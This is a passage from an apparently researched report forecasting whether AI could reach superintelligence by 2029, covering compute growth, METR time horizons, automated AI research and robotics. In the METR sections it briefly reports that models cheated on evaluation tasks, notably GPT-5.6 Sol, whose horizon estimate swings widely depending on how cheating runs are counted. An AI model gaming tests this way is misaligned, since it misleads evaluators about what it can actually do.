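| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |

Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train the ten largest AI models at any time grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024.

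In July 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from July 2025 to the end of 2029, about four and a half years, it would be about 1,350 times as large, or 7 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold a year, gives 2.5 × 10²⁹ to 1.5 × 10³⁰.

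Computing power may grow more slowly than the trend suggests. At the trend's pace, someone should have completed a training run five times as large by July 2026. Companies rarely publish these figures, so a larger run may exist, but growth may also have slowed.

Part of the past growth also came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4 times a year and estimates that it will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. After 2027, growth would have to come from more or better chips, and the total computing power of new chips is growing only 2.5 times a year. A training run can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

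The next table shows how much these doubts matter. Its costs start from about $500 million for Grok 4, close to Epoch AI's estimate, and assume chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its current rate.

| Assumption | Largest run by the end of 2029 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5 times a year from July 2025 | 7 × 10²⁹ | $110 billion |
| 5 times a year until the end of 2027, then 2.5 times | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | $28 billion |
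| No growth until July 2026, then 5 times a year | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | $22 billion |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year from July 2025 | 3 × 10²⁸ | $5 billion |

Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent story. The two middle rows are close to Epoch AI's figure and seem the most plausible.

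Very large training runs would also stop being rare. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI projects more than 200 such models by the start of 2030.

### Chips, electricity, data and money

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Colossus 2 could therefore do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations in nine months. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the largest site kept growing at that rate, it would have about eight million by early 2029, enough for 8 × 10²⁸ operations in nine months. Reaching the middle rows of the table would take about two such sites working together, and reaching the top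 row would take nine. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, so using two sites seems realistic, although developers also need their chips to serve customers.

Electricity and chips were the two tightest limits in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. Epoch AI expected single sites to draw one to five gigawatts by 2030. The largest are now approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. A site with eight million H100-equivalents would need about five gigawatts at today's efficiency, though newer chips should reduce that.

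Construction time is a firmer constraint. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If work starts in December 2026, the site opens in about January 2029, and a nine-month training run there would end that October. So nearly all the large sites that could train a model for release by the end of 2029 must already be under construction or be started within months.

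Data looks like a limit only for the older style of training, in which models learn mainly from text written by people. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 750 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Developers can reuse text a few times and add images, video and text written by other models. They can also train a model on problems with checkable answers and use its successful attempts as new training data. That helps in mathematics and programming, but for skills such as choosing a research project, good examples are scarcer and feedback is slow.

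Money may matter more than data. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and the current rate is higher. A single $110 billion run would cost more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in July 2026, when it passed $100 billion. The richest companies could afford a $28 billion run, particularly if revenue keeps growing. These costs include only the share of the chips' working life used in training, so a company has to spend much more upfront to buy the chips.

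Investors became more nervous in autumn 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists worries about financing and the returns on AI spending among the causes. But two weeks later, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The strongest laboratories can evidently still raise money. Companies that borrow to build data centres are more exposed, since lenders may demand higher interest when share prices fall.

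Even a serious slump in spending would have a limited effect by 2029. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months on the current trend, so halving every developer's budget would set the largest training run back by about five months, and cutting budgets by nine-tenths would set it back by about 17. Sites that will open in 2027 and 2028 already have at least part of their funding, so a slump now would mostly reduce the computing available in 2029 and later.

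### How METR measures the length of a task

Training compute measures what goes into a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what a model can do with its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. The length is the time a human expert needs, and the AI itself usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method that it used for most of 2026:

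1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, 228 of them in this version. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. METR averages their successful times, using a geometric mean so that one very slow person has less influence. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
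3. The AI attempts each task six times with a set of software tools, and METR's staff look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (H/t)^k

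Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model has one-to-one odds of success on a task of length H. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so if k is one, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of three hours.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

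| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the fifth from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the update's result for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

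The doubling time depends on the starting date. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. One objection is that part of this growth was easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours. But the horizon has kept growing quickly since it left that range. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to a 40-hour week is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months.

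### Extending the trend to December 2029

Most of the disagreement about the doubling time falls between seven months, the long-run average, and four months, which is slightly slower than the recent pace. The table applies both to three starting points, assuming a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Starting point | December 2029, doubling every 7 months | December 2029, doubling every 4 months |
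|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks at 50% success: 40 hours in September 2026 | 1,900 hours (almost a year) | 34,000 hours (17 years) |
| METR's tasks at 80% success: 3.1 hours in May 2026 | 220 hours (five and a half weeks) | 5,300 hours (nearly three years) |
| OpenAI's internal work at 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 11 hours | 190 hours (almost five weeks) |

The doubling time alone changes the answer by a factor of about 17 to 24. The starting point matters even more. The last row shows why a forecaster can accept the exponential trend and still expect far less by 2029.

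The 3.1 hours in the second row is METR's result for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, published on 8 May 2026. In Wave 8 of LEAP, a survey that had opened 18 days earlier and closed three days later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and three among the public. The Mythos result was above the public's forecast and within 25 minutes of the other two. GPT-6 Astra has very probably passed those as well, since its 80% horizon would be below 3.5 hours only if it were less than an eleventh of its 50% horizon.

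The panel also estimated when a model would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks, and the median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the task length a model can handle at that success rate doubled every seven months from Mythos' 3.1 hours, it would reach eight hours by about February 2027. If it doubled every four months, it would have reached eight hours this autumn. The median expert was therefore expecting a sharp slowdown, but there has been no sign of one.

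### What the extrapolation leaves out

The most serious problem is that software tasks with checkable answers are not typical of work. In November 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on tasks that their own staff give to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these figures with METR-style horizons inferred from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

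The gap is probably smaller than it looks. METR's human testers are new to each project, so a task that takes them two hours might take an employee far less. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. If more than one in five were impossible at every task length, even a perfect worker could not succeed 80% of the time, and so would have no 80% horizon. But METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

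METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR to use, and its staff found none good enough. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar"; a year earlier, every model was clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models' judgment is therefore improving, but METR has too few of these tasks to estimate how fast.

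Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks in the earlier version take people 16 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take at least eight. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reports that METR's own staff have warned people not to read too much into such results, and that one of them, David Rein, called the measurement "extremely noisy". Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable.

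These errors affect the starting point more than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A plausible systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the dates by only about five months. The doubling time could also be distorted if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but the reanalysis could not test this.

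Nobody has defined superintelligence as a time horizon of any particular length. METR compares AI with skilled professionals, whereas a superintelligence must be far better than the best people. METR also couldn't check a 17-year horizon by 2029, since nobody can finish a 17-year task before then. The closest thing to a threshold is the strict definition by Genewein and colleagues, which requires an AI to achieve more than tens of thousands of experts could in ten years, equivalent to at least 100,000 years of work. The comparison is loose because hours spread across a huge team are not equivalent to one person's hours. But starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, the horizon would reach that length in about 2034 if it doubled every four months and in about 2039 if it doubled every seven. Reaching it by 2029 would require a doubling time of less than two months, which might happen if AI began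 to speed up its own development.

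## Could AI that does AI research reach superintelligence by 2029?

AI could speed up its own development by taking over AI research, and nearly every forecast of superintelligence before 2030 assumes that it will. For this to produce superintelligence by the end of 2029, AI would probably have to automate almost all of the research by about 2028, and each improvement would then have to bring the next one sooner. Estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 range from 20% (Ege Erdil) to more than 50% (Daniel Kokotajlo). AI now chooses small experiments more efficiently than human experts, but in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its research as a whole.

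### How the loop would work

A laboratory improves its models through a repeated cycle:

1. Researchers choose a problem, such as how to filter training data.
2. They design an experiment and write the code for it.
3. They run the experiment, often by training a small model.
4. They interpret the result and decide what to try next.
5. They put the changes that work into the next large model.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If it did every step of the research, a laboratory could add researchers by running more copies of it instead of hiring people. The copies would try to make the next model more capable or more efficient. Better research by that model, or more copies of it on the same chips, could then bring the next improvement sooner.

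This process is called recursive self-improvement, although people also use the phrase when AI merely helps human researchers. Toner, Beers and colleagues write in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take this help as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

A simple model shows when the loop would speed up. Suppose that a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and that AI does all its research. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work those chips can do, so that research proceeds at a rate proportional to S. Let C be all the research done so far, and suppose that

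S = C^r

Each doubling of C then multiplies S by 2^r. The next doubling requires twice as much new research as the last, but the laboratory works 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2/2^r times as long. If r is above one, each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency, so the doublings speed up, and if r is below one, they slow down.

The table assumes that the first doubling of research takes six months.

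| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Efficiency gain after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | About 8 times |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 64 times |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | About 8,000 times |
| 1.5 | 4.2 months | 3 months | Unlimited, after about 20 months |

The last row is impossible in practice, because no program can get unlimited work out of a fixed set of chips. But the table shows why informed people disagree so widely, since a modest increase in r can turn an eightfold gain into explosive growth. Estimating r is hard because laboratories have added staff and chips at the same time, which obscures what caused past gains. The value of r could also fall as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Nobody knows how large an efficiency gain superintelligence would require.

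### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

The best-known description of this loop is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarises its stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*:

- **2025 and 2026:** AI agents gradually improve.
- **Early to mid-2027:** Coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety as they race.
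- **By early 2028:** AI reaches superintelligence.
- **About 2029:** AI has automated most of the economy.

The last stage depends on much more than research software. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that such predictions often rest only on AI becoming more capable, with little analysis of how hard the new technology would be to build.

*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its own team thought likely. By the time it came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, and others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which leaves about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

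In December 2025, the group replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the loop and gives dates for three milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The second is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the third is superintelligence.

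AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved these dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for the second milestone moved about a year and a half earlier. One reason was that METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

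That cut exposed a weakness in the method, since nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group therefore gave the most weight to a different measure, how many times faster AI makes the programmers at AI companies. Its simple version assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(required speed-up − 1)/(present speed-up − 1)]

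Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present speed-up of two, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, must grow from one to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The next table shows results for different inputs, counted from mid-August 2026.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (average in a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |
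| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04 times (low end of a METR study) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The highest and lowest figures are probably both biased. Kokotajlo suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate the speed-up. METR thinks its own figure is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Until someone measures the present speed-up better, this method can't predict the arrival of an automated coder to within three years.

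If the middle row is right, AI would have about 19 months to get from automated programming to superintelligence by the end of 2029. *AI 2027* allows less than a year for that step. But the group's summer revision lowered the estimated probability of very fast transitions, because the forecast now includes the time a laboratory needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better method.

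The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Brendan Halstead, who worked on it, also allowed for obstacles it might leave out and lowered the chance to 60%. All the group's newest forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the real dates would be later if a government slowed the work down.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195. Lifland's equivalent range was 2028 to 2165. Ranges this wide make sense if the loop could start soon but current methods could also fail, stalling progress for decades.

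The group has forecast recent progress fairly well. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 forecasters and two colleagues came 10th and 16th, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But these ranks only weakly support the group's long-range dates, since people who predicted later dates scored just as well.

### Has AI research sped up yet?

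Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment.

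Automating part of a process often has a limited effect on the whole. If AI instantly does half the work on a project and people take as long as before to do the other half, the project finishes only twice as fast. Research could therefore speed up very little until AI can do almost everything, and then speed up suddenly. Google's finding is good evidence that no explosion had begun by October 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028.

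Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark and the October report can both be true, because the article defines the term loosely, as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors, and because a laboratory can release models more often without making more progress each year. The October finding deserves more weight because Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measurement.

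Google is nevertheless betting heavily on the stronger form. At an event in August 2026, its chief strategy officer for AI, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement the main reason for the industry's investment in data centres, the Chinese journalist 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon said current technology was far from an AI that could redesign itself, but thought one would probably arrive within a few years. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested 2027 or 2028 at the same event.

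These executives need investors to believe that the spending will pay off. But a joint statement that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reprints on his website presents a similar view as a warning. Its signatories, including the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

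### Can AI choose good experiments?

Besides writing code, a researcher must judge which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. AI researchers call this judgement "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured it separately from programming skill.

They wrote eight new problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. In each run, the tested model proposed an experiment in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 chip and reported the result. This repeated until the run had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. The tested model could see its score on one set of data, but its final score came from a hidden set.

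Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same coder and the same limits, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that took 10 hours to reach the score the expert reached in 20 would count as twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 20 models, with 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since then. The average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a laboratory could run about 30 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt.

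The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. This is probably partly because gains become small late in a run, so a slightly better solution can represent many hours of expert work. Efficiency matters more for the loop because it shows how much research a laboratory could do with its chips, but the three-month doubling does not mean that the quality of research results doubles every three months.

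The trend is also less than a year old. If efficiency kept doubling every three months from October 2026, the best model would be about 15,000 times as efficient as the experts by the end of 2029. If efficiency went back to doubling every 14 months, it would be about 15 times as efficient.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the fast TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Model. With the inputs Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, the model had given a 46% chance of superintelligence before 2030 and a median of mid-2030. With the TasteVal trend, the chance rose to 69% and the median moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes the trend continues and that skills they did not test, such as choosing a problem worth solving, improve equally fast. In November, Kokotajlo said an explosion before 2029 was more likely than not, which is a bolder claim than his August inputs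 implied.

The models did have weaknesses. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' official solutions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. But none of the human solutions had one either, so the problems may not have required a new idea.

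### What LEAP's experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4 of LEAP, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, to ask its panel about this feedback loop. The median expert expected gradual change, with value per employee at the top AI companies rising from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, or about 7% a year. If AI could replace nearly all researchers by then, a company would need far fewer people for each dollar of value.

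The panel also estimated when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. This forecast implies a lot of automation, but AI that does ordinary business tasks could make such companies possible without any explosion in research.

The survey wave closed before nearly all the evidence from 2026 appeared, and AI almost immediately reached the programming score that the median expert had expected for 2030. The survey is therefore a useful record of what experts believed at the end of 2025, but a poor guide to whether the loop can work.

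### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, so better software alone speeds up research less than the simple model assumes. A million brilliant researchers sharing one small data centre would spend most of their time waiting. If researchers and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computing power for experiments multiplies research by the square root of two, or about 1.41. Progress then accelerates only if r is above two, instead of above one.

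The main reply is that AI can learn more from each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9%, not counting better choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added the TasteVal trend, progress sustained itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

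But that result holds only if AI directs every experiment and the laboratory spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending goes to people, the loop works only in the upper half of the range. It fails altogether once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The TasteVal problems also ran on a single chip, whereas a laboratory must check whether a promising idea still works in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

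The mathematical results of 2026 hardly affect this objection, because a proof requires no experiments. OpenAI's model could test ideas about fluid flow by reasoning alone. TasteVal somewhat weakens the objection, which is still the best reason to expect a slower loop.

### Models learn poorly from experience

Human researchers get better over years of failed experiments, while a language model usually starts each task with the same abilities, plus whatever notes it can read. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve as they repeatedly play a complex board game called *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch AI found little evidence that they did.

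Laboratories can partly substitute for learning on the job by training the next model on records of what earlier copies tried. This is slower, but every copy of the new model benefits. Newer models are also better at using results within a single project. On TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their solution after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

The mathematical results have weakened this objection. OpenAI's copies solved the fluid-flow problem in about 88 hours, so AI can evidently make a major discovery without years of experience. The objection still matters for work that takes months and depends on undocumented knowledge, such as managing a large training run or a company. Epoch AI built its test to detect whether models can master the game, and the objection would be less serious if models released since July could do so.

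### AI does best when a computer can check the answer

Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* points out that reasoning models have made their most striking gains in fields where answers are easy to verify. The mathematical results fit this pattern, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line. They show how far AI can go in the most favourable conditions, so they don't weaken this objection.

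Much of AI research is checkable too, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error or runs faster. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that models depend on having a clear score. When they hid the scoring method and the practice scores on four of their problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. This comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with scores, and four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. An older model lost a similar share of its efficiency, so there is no sign that progress is slower on problems without a clear score.

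AI does worse at judging which research is worth doing. Anthropic built a separate test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the study, agreed with it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This objection is therefore stronger against superintelligence than against the start of the loop. AI could become extremely good at lowering a model's error without finding a way to train a model to run a company well, because there is no quick test for that skill. For the loop to end in superintelligence, automated researchers would have to find ways to teach skills that are slow or expensive to test.

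### Marcus' list of unmet challenges

Gary Marcus has tried to make this kind of doubt testable. In 2022, he and Wadhwa proposed a bet with Musk based on concrete tasks for 2029, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and set ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing biographies with no invented facts, producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, making a Nobel-worthy discovery and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

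Shortly before the fluid-flow proof, he judged that AI had met approximately none of them. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but solving a Millennium Prize problem is a discovery of similar rank. The computer-checked version of that proof also counts towards the challenge on checkable proofs, although one success doesn't show that OpenAI's model can handle every proof. Two of the ten challenges therefore look met or nearly met.

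Others still look difficult. EBR-bench's result supports Marcus' doubts about AI learning new games, though it used a board game instead of a video game. MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, has models rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. In July, the best score was 56%.

An AI could speed up AI research without being able to follow a film or write a prize-winning novel, so the challenges that remain unmet are weak evidence that the loop of AI improving AI will fail. But a superintelligence would have to meet all the cognitive challenges easily, so the list is more useful for testing whether superintelligence has arrived than for judging whether it is close.

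### The range of informed views

The mathematical results led the prominent podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

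AI that only matches the best experts is not yet superintelligent. Under Patel's timeline, it could become superintelligent by the end of 2029 only if it did so very soon after matching them.

Ege Erdil has seen the same results but gives an explosion before 2029 only about a 20% chance, with a median of 2040 for full automation. These figures are compatible because Erdil could think that the loop has a real chance of working soon, but that if it doesn't, progress will depend on slower things, such as building data centres and collecting experience of real jobs.

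Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research is more like mathematics, where thought alone can solve a problem, or like an experimental science, where equipment limits the speed of progress. Measurements such as Google's internal index should help settle this during 2027. If AI is close to running the loop by itself, progress should become faster than the earlier trend without a matching increase in computing power. If the trend is still steady at the end of 2027, only two years would remain for the loop to begin and reach superintelligence before 2030.

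## What can robots do without human help today?

Robots pick goods in some warehouses with over 99% reliability and very little human help. No robot has cleaned a whole kitchen or cooked a full meal on its own, and the best-known humanoid on sale for housework still relies on remote operators. Robot software improved quickly in the autumn of 2026, but mostly in laboratories and simulations. The evidence that robots will do a few fixed jobs in many workplaces by 2029 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they will do general housework by then.

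### Epoch AI's results by task

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI and judged each by the best robot available, whatever its shape. They considered only autonomous robots, which rules out most of the industrial robots now in use. Each task falls into one of five stages:

- **Early research:** Robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in the lab:** Robots have some of the skills, but only under severe restrictions.
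- **Validated in the lab:** Robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** Robots do real work, but only in a few places or under narrow conditions.
- **Production deployment:** Robots do the job commercially, and it pays.

| Task | Stage | Best results | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% reliable | Close to human |
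| Sort parcels on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | 95% accurate over one hour | About 4 times slower |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 on jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Every part of the job, often not at the first try | Slow |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% on four rigid plugs, but only in open ports | 27 seconds a plug |
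| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loading a dishwasher and wiping counters, on different robots | About 40% slower at the dishwasher |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Positioning planks while a person drives the screws | No figure |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single dishes, such as an omelette or a sandwich | 2.5 times slower for the sandwich |

Robots can pick goods in warehouses because engineers can design the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows and retrieves goods, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, is autonomous only while unloading, so an employee has to bring it to the right place.

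Laundry shows the same pattern. A DYNA Robotics machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, and the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. But towels and napkins are flat and uniform, unlike a family's laundry.

Moving around is easier for robots than handling things. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. That is why delivery robots, underwater inspection vehicles and driverless cars reached customers before household helpers did.

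Reliability is a bigger obstacle than speed, especially in long chores. A robot three times slower than a person can still do almost seven hours of human work a day if it runs for 20 hours. But if it succeeds at each step 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a 20-step chore only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it would finish 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98%. These figures are too pessimistic for tidying, where robots can often retry a failed step, but some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

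Makers' videos are a poor guide to what robots can do without human help. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten such videos in October. Three, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and five did not state whether it was.

### How a robot foundation model works

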